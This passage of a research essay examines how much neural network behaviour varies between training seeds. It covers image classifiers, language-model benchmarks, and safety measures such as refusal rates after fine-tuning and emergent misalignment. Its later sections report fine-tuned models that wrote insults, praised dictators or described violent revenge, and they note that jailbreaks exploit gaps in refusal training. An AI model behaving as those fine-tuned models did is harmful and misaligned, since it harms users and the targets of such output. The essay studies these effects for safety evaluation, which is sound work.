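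A loss barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't prove that they lie in separate valleys either. Kwok and colleagues cite work suggesting that curved paths of low loss connect most or all good solutions. Similarly, Stein and Newman's particle went around high barriers once it could move in more than one dimension.

Fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights, was usually more stable than training from scratch. Averages over post-training seeds may therefore show only part of the variation that new pretraining runs would add. But more pretraining did not always improve stability. In BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers after fine-tuning on two of five language tasks. Kwok and colleagues also found cases of this when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent model, on math problems.

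### Where the analogy fails

A magnet in equilibrium keeps moving between states, and a measurement averages over the ones it visits. The developer of a neural network releases the weights from one moment in training, usually the last. If the training data are the disorder, the deployed model is a single state, and no thermal average smooths out its peculiarities.

There is also no Gibbs distribution over training runs. In a magnet, the probability of a state is exp(−E/T)/Z, so the energy determines it. The probability that a recipe produces certain weights depends on the whole training procedure, and nobody has a general formula for it in terms of the loss. Lee and colleagues showed that in their solvable limit, if only the last layer learns, the trained networks are distributed like samples from a Bayesian posterior, which has the Gibbs form. If all layers learn, gradient descent in general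 does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model, even in that limit. Results that depend on a partition function therefore don't carry over to training runs. For example, we have no reason to expect that a third of some variance lies between runs, as it does between samples of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick glass.

Physicists define self-averaging by taking larger and larger samples of the same material. Wiseman and Domany could simulate a lattice with 64 times as many sites and keep everything else the same. A larger language model usually also has more layers, more data, a different learning rate and different post-training, so it is not just a larger sample of the same system. Developers could train several runs at each of a few sizes and check whether R falls, but extrapolating from small models would be risky, because in Wiseman and Domany's weakly disordered magnets R was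 small in small samples and rose steadily as they grew.

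## Sixty thousand image classifiers that are nearly equally good

Summers and Dinneen's networks had nearly the same accuracy in every run. Some of the small remaining spread may have been test noise, and finding out how much takes very many runs. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 epochs, repeating each length 60,000 times and varying only the random choices.

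After 64 epochs, mean accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. A few runs passed 95%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, which might seem like a reason to train many times and keep the best network.

### Lucky on one half of the test

To check whether that would help, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scored every network on both. If some networks were really better, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. They did after 4 epochs of training, but after 64 epochs the correlation between the two scores had almost disappeared, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half must have beaten the mean there by roughly 0.27 points, but they beat it by only 0.02 on the second half.

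So most of the spread after 64 epochs is test noise. Each network gets a somewhat different set of images wrong, and by chance some networks make fewer of their mistakes on the test images.

### Subtracting the test noise

A network's true error rate is the probability that it misclassifies a new image from the same source as the test images. The between-run variance is the variance of this rate across training runs of the same recipe. A finite test can't measure the true error rate exactly, but Jordan found a way to estimate the between-run variance from one.

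Let eᵢ be 1 if a network gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The test error is the average of the eᵢ over n images, so its variance across runs is

Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σ Var(eᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the second sum covers all pairs of different images.

If a share pᵢ of runs get image i wrong, then Var(eᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is never more than ¼, so the whole first term is at most 1/(4n) and vanishes as the test grows. It is the test noise. The covariance in the second term is positive if the runs that get image i wrong also tend to get image j wrong. There are n(n − 1) such terms, so dividing by n² does not make them vanish. On an infinite test only they would remain, and the between-run variance is exactly the average covariance between two randomly drawn images. Subtracting the first term and rescaling gives the estimator:

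between-run variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for dividing n(n − 1) covariances by n². Jordan proved that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over random test sets.

For the 64-epoch networks, the variance on the test set was 0.0222 squared points, of which 0.0011 remained after the subtraction. The true error rates therefore have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points around a mean of 5.58%. The relative variance R is about 0.00004, so the average over runs describes any one of these networks very well.

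The estimator needs many runs because it computes a small difference between two larger numbers. With 100 runs, the uncertainty in the test-set variance alone would have been about three times that difference.

Networks trained for only 4 epochs really did differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 after the correction. But the small number of epochs may not be the reason. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) used a faster recipe of at most 20 epochs, with 10,000 runs for each of several settings. The between-run variance was at least five times smaller than the test-set variance in every setting, and the paper concludes that between-run variance depends more on how fast training converges than on how long it lasts.

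The spread on the test set can also hide a change in the between-run variance. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated between-run variance rose fivefold.

### Different mistakes, same error rate

The between-run variance is small because mistakes on different images are almost independent across runs. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Among the 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

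This is the block argument with images as the blocks. Individual predictions still differ, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. Two 128-epoch runs gave different answers on 5.19% of the test images, or about 520. Yet the scores of two 64-epoch runs typically differ by only about 20 images, because nearly all the disagreements cancel.

Jordan also proved that some spread on a finite test is unavoidable. The proof uses an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that identically trained networks are well calibrated as a group. For example, of the images that 30 to 40% of the networks call cats, 30 to 40% are cats. For a task with two classes, this implies that the variance of the test noise is the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. This formula accurately predicted the spread in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. Researchers can apply it after a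 single training run, but it assumes that the between-run variance is negligible, so it cannot detect a recipe where that variance is large.

### Where real differences remain

Jordan found two exceptions. The first is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Test noise accounted for almost all of the variation in BERT-base's scores but almost none of the variation in BERT-large's. The table compares these results with the image classifiers, including 1,000 networks that Jordan trained on ImageNet.

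| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Standard deviation of the true error rate (points) | Share of test-set variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Jordan does not explain the instability of BERT-large. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had found that scores on MRPC formed two separate peaks because some runs failed to learn the task at all. Retraining and keeping the best run makes sense for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it mostly selects for luck on the validation set.

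The second exception is more important for safety. Jordan also tested the ImageNet networks on three sets of images unlike their training data: sketches, artistic renderings, and photographs of objects in unusual positions. The standard deviation of the true error rate across runs was between 0.179 and 0.257 points on these shifted sets, compared with 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set meant to match the original. The between-run variance on the shifted sets was therefore at least six times that on ImageNet-V2, and about 28 to 57 times that on the original test set.

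A network that did well on one shifted set was not generally better on the others. Scores on the sketches and the artistic renderings were weakly correlated, probably because both sets contain sketch-like images, but scores on the sketches and the unusual photographs were almost unrelated.

### Why safety tests resemble the shifted case

Jordan leaves open why shifted images make the runs differ more. One plausible reason is that training pushes runs toward the same answers only on inputs like the training data. In the infinitely wide networks of Lee and colleagues, runs agree exactly on the training inputs and can differ on any others. If the test images also share an unfamiliar feature, such as being line drawings, a network that handles this feature badly will get many of them wrong, which makes the covariances positive.

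Many safety tests deliberately use prompts that differ from the training data. Post-training covers only some kinds of harmful requests, and people who write jailbreaks look for phrasings it doesn't cover, such as role-play or unusual encodings. Test sets often contain many prompts built from the same template, so a model that is vulnerable to the template fails on many prompts at once. On adversarial prompts, Chang and colleagues measured standard deviations of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds, compared with 0.15 points from sampling.

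A test of plainly worded harmful requests, like those in the post-training data, is closer to the unshifted case, so its average may describe each run well. Even on shifted images, Jordan's networks differed by only a fraction of a point. His results are a reason to expect larger differences on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, but we can't use them to predict how large those differences will be.

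### Ten runs of a 7B language model

Nobody has trained a large language model 60,000 times, but for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters ten times on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They changed only the seed for the initial weights and kept the order of the data fixed. The table gives some of their results. Its last column is the usual standard error of a test score, which is their 95% interval divided by 1.96.

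| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard error of one test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 3,610 | 16.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

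The standard deviation between runs was below 0.9 points on every benchmark with more than a thousand questions. Madaan and colleagues note that it is generally well below the 95% interval, but this compares one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. The results are mixed when the standard deviation is compared with one standard error.

Jordan's formula implies that if mistakes on different questions were independent across runs, the spread between runs could not exceed the standard error. It would usually be smaller, because some questions are easy or hard for every run. HellaSwag fits this pattern. On BIG-Bench Hard the spread is larger than the standard error, which suggests that the runs really differ, with a standard deviation of at least about 0.7 points. This estimate is rough because there were only ten runs and the reported spreads are averages over 21 checkpoints (saved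 copies of the model) from throughout training.

On GSM8K, the spread is a tenth of the mean score, which is as low as many failure rates in safety tests.

### Other language models trained several times

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was consistent within each size except for two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, where the loss suddenly spiked during training and accuracy dropped. Larger models in this suite were therefore not more reliable.

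Even the consistent runs gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of these runs assigned to the next token. For part of training, the runs became less alike even as all of them got better at predicting text. On rare words, their predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began.

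Later work mostly confirms that aggregate scores are stable:

- Three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, though their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points.
- Five runs of a 400-million-parameter model in *ReScraper* (2026) had a mean of 0.154 on a benchmark called Core, with a standard deviation of 0.004.
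- The Delphi suite includes three runs at each of two much larger training budgets. *Meta Models* (2026) predicted their final losses from the training configuration with average errors of 0.005 and 0.006 nats (the unit of loss). If runs with the same configuration got the same prediction, their losses were within about 0.02 nats of each other.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports a less reassuring result. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random initialization or data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, enough to hide the difference between two architectures.

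A developer with only one training run can get a rough idea of how much a benchmark's score would vary between runs from how much it fluctuates between the last few checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of a single run. However, another run could still go wrong even if this one ends smoothly, as two of the PolyPythias did.

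Separate training runs disagree less when the models are larger, but the improvement is slow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much next-token predictions differ between runs, using a quantity that behaves like a variance. In the Delphi and DataDecide model suites, this quantity fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.15 and −0.20. Making a model a hundred times larger therefore leaves 40 to 50% of the disagreement, whereas strong self-averaging would leave 1%. DataDecide models disagreed more on specialized text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs, which fits Jordan's finding about shifted images.

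Post-training can add much larger differences. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) found in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* that changing the fine-tuning seed significantly affected both overall scores and individual predictions on two standard collections of language tasks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between post-training seeds was about twice the usual test error. The most extreme case is *Projected Distillation* (2026), where three post-training seeds of one recipe scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics benchmark. Their mean is 58.3%, and no model scored within ten points of it. The spread between training runs was about fifty times the spread between sampling seeds.

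## Skills that some training runs learn and others do not

When one of three runs scores far below the others, we can't tell whether the low score was an accident or one of two normal outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models per recipe and found skills that some runs learn and others do not. Scores on such a skill form two clusters, and the mean falls between them, where there are few or no runs.

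### Adding longer numbers than in training

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum starting from its last digit, with markers for the digit positions, which makes the task easier to learn. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct. They trained each model size 200 times with different seeds.

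None of the smallest models could add 40-digit numbers. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens) per layer, some runs did well while others still failed. As the models grew, more runs succeeded, but some failed even at the largest sizes. Test noise can't explain the gap between successful and failed runs, because each model answered 64,000 sums, enough to measure its accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point.

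### Why the mean, the mode and a single run disagree

Suppose a run that learns a skill scores 90% and a run that doesn't scores 0%. Suppose also that the share of runs that learn the skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes, from the smallest to the largest. The mean accuracy then rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, although no run has any of these scores. The most common score is 0% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones.

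Most studies of model size train only one model per size. In this example, accuracy would jump once from 0% to 90% and stay there in 54% of such studies, but the jump could come at any of the three steps. In another 39%, accuracy would fall back to 0% at least once as the models grew.

If a share p of the runs learns the skill and the rest score zero, the relative variance R is (1 − p)/p, whatever the successful runs score. R is 1 when half the runs succeed. In the example, R falls from 4 at the smallest size to 0.25 at the largest.

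The addition results followed this pattern, with the mode jumping at a certain size and the mean rising more gradually. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose more gradually, except between two and three layers, where success first appeared. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that an ability can seem to appear abruptly because researchers plot only one run per size, even though the probability of learning it changes gradually.

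Using the same seed at every model size doesn't solve this, because the seed produces unrelated initial weights at each size. In a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose accuracy jumped with size and another whose accuracy rose almost linearly.

The counting task also had a range of widths where wider models had lower mean accuracy. Over this range, successful runs were more accurate at greater widths, but fewer runs succeeded. If we saw only the mean, we might conclude that wider models count worse.

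### Multiple-choice answers

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of models with public weights. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on different mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mix.

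When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0%. At 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The models near 0% scored lower because they did not answer in the required format. The clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a run learned the format, although some runs in the upper cluster also recovered some knowledge.

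With the same 10% mix, all the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. This difference may not be due to size alone, because the larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones only two. In a smaller experiment with 20 runs per mix, when the share of questions was lower, some runs of the larger models also learned the skill and others did not.

### Two rules that fit the same data

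In the third experiment, small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" Two rules produce this question. The correct one moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and a superficial one moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. They differ on "The dog that can swim will bark", where the superficial rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

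All the questions in the training data fit both rules. The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and copying statements with a clause in the middle, like the one about the barking dog, made them more likely to learn the correct rule. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of such statements, with 80 runs per setting, and tested the models on sentences where the rules differ. A model scores 100% if it always applies the correct rule and 0% if it always applies the superficial one.

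When 10% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the mean across runs was about 80%, but each run was either at 0% or in a cluster from 80% to 100%. Even when all the copied statements had one, some runs still learned the superficial rule. The two rules resemble the up and down states of a ferromagnet, and the copied statements act like a weak field that favours one of them.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), an earlier study of the same task, tracked 50 runs for each data mix throughout training. Every run was perfect on new sentences of the kind it had trained on. On sentences where the rules give different answers, some runs settled at 100% or 0% accuracy, while others kept swinging until training ended. The released version of a model with such swings would depend on when its developer stopped training, as well as on the seed.

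### Checking that there are two clusters

An all-or-nothing score can create an apparent split between training runs that differ only slightly. If one wrong digit makes a 40-digit sum count as wrong, a small difference in accuracy per digit becomes a large difference in the score. Some researchers have argued that many emergent abilities are artifacts of this kind and disappear under a continuous measure.

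Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss, which changes smoothly with the probabilities a model assigns. For each sum they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, because most tokens are easy and a plain average over tokens would have hidden the failures. They then averaged this loss over all the sums. The runs still formed two clusters. The loss on MMLU answers also showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, both among the 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on 5% questions and among the larger models. Models with similar accuracy can therefore belong to different clusters.

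They also used the dip test from *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985). The test takes the curve that gives, for each score, the share of runs at or below it, and finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve is closest. The dip is the largest gap between the two curves. To judge whether a dip is large, we compare it with the dips in random samples from a flat distribution, which for large samples is the hardest single-peaked distribution to tell apart from one with several peaks.

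For the loss of the 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on 10% questions, p was below 0.001, meaning that fewer than one in a thousand flat samples would have a dip that large. The result for question formation was also significant. The test shows that there is more than one peak, but not how many peaks there are or how many runs belong to each.

The training loss of 80 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

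### What happens as models grow

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in the PolyPythias, a set of full pretraining runs. In one test, the model had to complete the second copy of a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

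| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | All runs fail | Runs split, and more of them succeed as size grows |
| Counting | All runs fail with one layer | Runs split, then all succeed at the largest sizes |
| Multiple choice, 10% questions | Runs split | All runs answer in the required format |
| Repeating a sequence | Some runs never learn | All runs learn |
| Question formation, 90% helpful statements | All runs score around 70% (3 layers) | Most runs score 100%, some 0% (6 layers) |

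The first four tasks seem to follow one pattern. No run can learn the skill below some minimum model size, some runs learn it above that size, and nearly all runs learn it in much larger models. Runs near the minimum are like samples of a random magnet at its critical point, where some samples are in one phase and others are in the other.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest a reason for this split. Models abruptly learned to repeat the sequence, often between one saved checkpoint and the next, and the timing varied from run to run. They learned it when several attention heads began to pick out the relevant earlier tokens. Copying those heads' attention patterns into the previous checkpoint produced most of the improvement early. Larger models learned these patterns sooner on average. Part of the split could therefore come from the fixed length of training, because some small models had not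 yet learned the skill when training stopped.

This can't be the whole explanation for question formation, where runs differed more when the models were larger. The three-layer models applied neither rule consistently. A six-layer model could apply one rule consistently, but runs differed in which rule they learned. If 70% of the larger models scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their mean would be 70%, the same as if every smaller model scored 70%. A user of a small model would then get wrong answers 30% of the time, while a user of a large one would get either all right answers or all wrong ones, depending on the run.

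Broad averages can hide such splits. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy in these same runs was mostly consistent across seeds. Model size also affects how closely runs agree in ordinary text prediction. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger models' predictions became more alike again across seeds late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never did.

### Earlier evidence from BERT and image classifiers

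Researchers had known for several years that runs with the same test accuracy can behave differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the second sentence was the first with its subject and object swapped, so that the correct answer was no, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The mean was 19% and the standard deviation 17 points, which gives an R of about 0.8. McCoy and colleagues did not report that the scores formed separate clusters.

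In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. An arbitrary choice such as the seed then determines which model the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a flaw in the data itself, which would make every run fail in the same way.

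Across 50 training runs of an image classifier with different seeds, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier with much more pretraining varied less between runs on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller classifier).

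In *The MultiBERTs*, the study closest to safety, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times and used each model to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's choices of male or female pronouns and the actual share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

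Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered average bias from 0.42 to 0.26, but the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A developer who treated one model could therefore end up with a more biased model than an untreated one from another seed. For this reason, Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about a training procedure from claims about one model it produced.

### Larger models, and behaviors instead of skills

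The evidence for two clusters comes mostly from small models. The PolyPythias have fewer than a billion parameters. The Qwen runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they may differ from one another less, or in different ways, than separately pretrained models do.

Weaker evidence comes from a model with 35 billion parameters. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeatedly fine-tuned an agent that operates websites by clicking and typing. In the hardest case they checked for clusters, the agent had to click a filter for remote jobs. Four runs in ten clustered around a success rate of 9%, and the others around 80%. An earlier draft had reported no successes in 14 attempts and concluded that training could not teach this action. When they trained five models, the success rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

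The dip test gave p = 0.07 with only ten runs and p = 0.38 with five, so the two clusters are less certain than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. About half of the variance on this task came from which batch of fine-tuning data the researchers had collected, and about 10% came from the training seed. When they reused parts of one batch, none of 24 runs had a success rate below 10%, compared with three of ten runs with separately collected data. An average over seeds with the data held fixed could therefore miss the failing cluster.

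Apart from the gender bias in MultiBERTs, these studies all measured skills, whereas safety researchers mostly want to know about behaviors, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, using many examples, which may make refusals more consistent across runs than a skill that a model barely has the capacity to learn. But the examples could fit two rules, as the training questions did. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests, or only requests worded like the harmful ones in its training data. The two rules would give the same results on a test with similar wording and different results on a jailbreak. None of these experiments tested whether runs split this way.

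## Harmful behavior after fine-tuning with different seeds

Developers often take a released model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on their own data. This can weaken the refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues measured how much the damage depends on the post-training seed.

### Harmless data, five seeds

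The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, without any safety-related questions. Five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, with a checkpoint after each of five epochs, gave 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added another 50. Each checkpoint's harmfulness score is the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests that it fulfilled.

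Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every pairing, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

All five models were far from safe, but the spread between them is larger relative to the refusal rate than to the harmfulness score. If the standard deviation across seeds was about 4 percentage points, which is typical for five values with this range, the relative variance R of the harmfulness score is only about 0.003. The same two models refused 27% and 18% of the requests, so one refused a third less often than the other, and R for the refusal rate is about twelve times as large.

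In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds. The harmfulness scores were much lower, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The damage therefore came mainly from the content or format of the new answers, though the seed affected how large it was.

### Training noise and sampling noise

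The scores of 0.73 and 0.82 come from tests at temperature 0.7, so part of the difference is sampling noise. Fraser and colleagues report ranges instead of variances, but the noise can be bounded from the number of requests. For a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and scores from five tests of one model would typically span less than 5 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of at least 3 points between training runs. This estimate is probably too high for a typical setting, because the range was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch.

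In the tests at temperature 0, nearly all of the spread comes from training, but that spread can be larger or smaller than the part of the spread at temperature 0.7 that comes from training. Suppose one run complies with a request 45% of the time at temperature 0.7 and another complies 55% of the time. At temperature 0, the first may always refuse and the second always comply, so a small difference between runs can become a complete one. A difference can also disappear, because runs that comply 10% and 40% of the time at temperature 0.7 may both refuse at temperature 0.

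Across five tests at a temperature of 0.7, one fine-tuned model's scores varied more than those of the model it came from. Fine-tuning had apparently increased the number of requests that the model might either refuse or comply with. Given the same request to insult Asian students, it rebuked the user in one test and wrote the insults in another.

On average the Llama models were more harmful at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped a lot. A researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite.

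### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area can change a model's behavior in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

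Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably harmful behavior appears after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the largest model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun.

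They measured misalignment by the gap between the average scores of the secure and insecure versions. They used two seeds and called the misalignment consistent if the gap was statistically significant with both. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion. Three other models were significantly misaligned with one seed, and six were not significantly misaligned with either. For one small model, they had data from only one seed. The table shows the five models that were significantly misaligned with at least one seed, and one of the six that were not.

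| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
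| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

A result that is significant with one seed and not with the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so the difference of 0.95 between its two gaps is well within the test noise. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the significance threshold with its first seed. The difference between seeds is clearest for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein list as having no misalignment. Insecure code made this model slightly worse than secure code did with one seed, and slightly better with the other. These two gaps are almost three standard errors apart.

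Across the 11 models with two seeds, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.5 points, including test noise. That is small compared with DeepSeek-V3.1's gap but as large as the gaps of most other models. Both seeds fine-tune the same released weights, so this figure leaves out the effects of the pretraining run.

### Clusters or a continuum?

Two seeds per model are too few to show whether the runs of one recipe form clusters. The runs of all 12 models together appear to split into misaligned and unaffected groups, since none of the 23 gaps lies between 0.35 and 0.99. This split is mostly between models, because only Qwen3-30B-Base has a run on each side.

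The timing of the effect suggests that the difference between seeds is one of degree. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during the roughly 40 steps of training. In the three models that were misaligned with only one seed, the gap with that seed was still not significant at step 28, 32 or 36, depending on the model. The runs with the other seed may have been only slightly behind when training stopped. Even in Qwen3-235B, where both seeds ended with similar gaps, the last checkpoint without a significant gap was step 24 for one seed and step 12 for the other.

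By these points the models had usually learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked more directly for separate outcomes. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would learn the advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They then looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest difference in alignment within such pairs shrank steadily as they added test questions, much as Jordan's lucky image classifiers lost their lead on the second half of the test set. In most of their other experiments, misalignment also increased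 as the training loss fell.

The degree of misalignment seems to depend mainly on how much of the narrow data a run has learned. I put only moderate weight on this, because Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, not the seed. Ruling out two clusters of runs would require training one recipe with dozens of seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did with small models.

### Why other studies find it everywhere

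Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment in all four models they tested. This hardly conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's two out of twelve, because Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, and Costa and Vicente's two open models have 235 and 397 billion. The other two models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found the effect in GPT-4o.

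The two studies' effect sizes are harder to reconcile. On the same eight questions, GPT-4o's alignment score after fine-tuning on insecure code was 28 points out of 100 below the secure control in one study and about 12 points below it in the other. Differences in training settings, judging, or the particular training runs could explain this gap. We can't separate these explanations without repeated training runs of GPT-4o.

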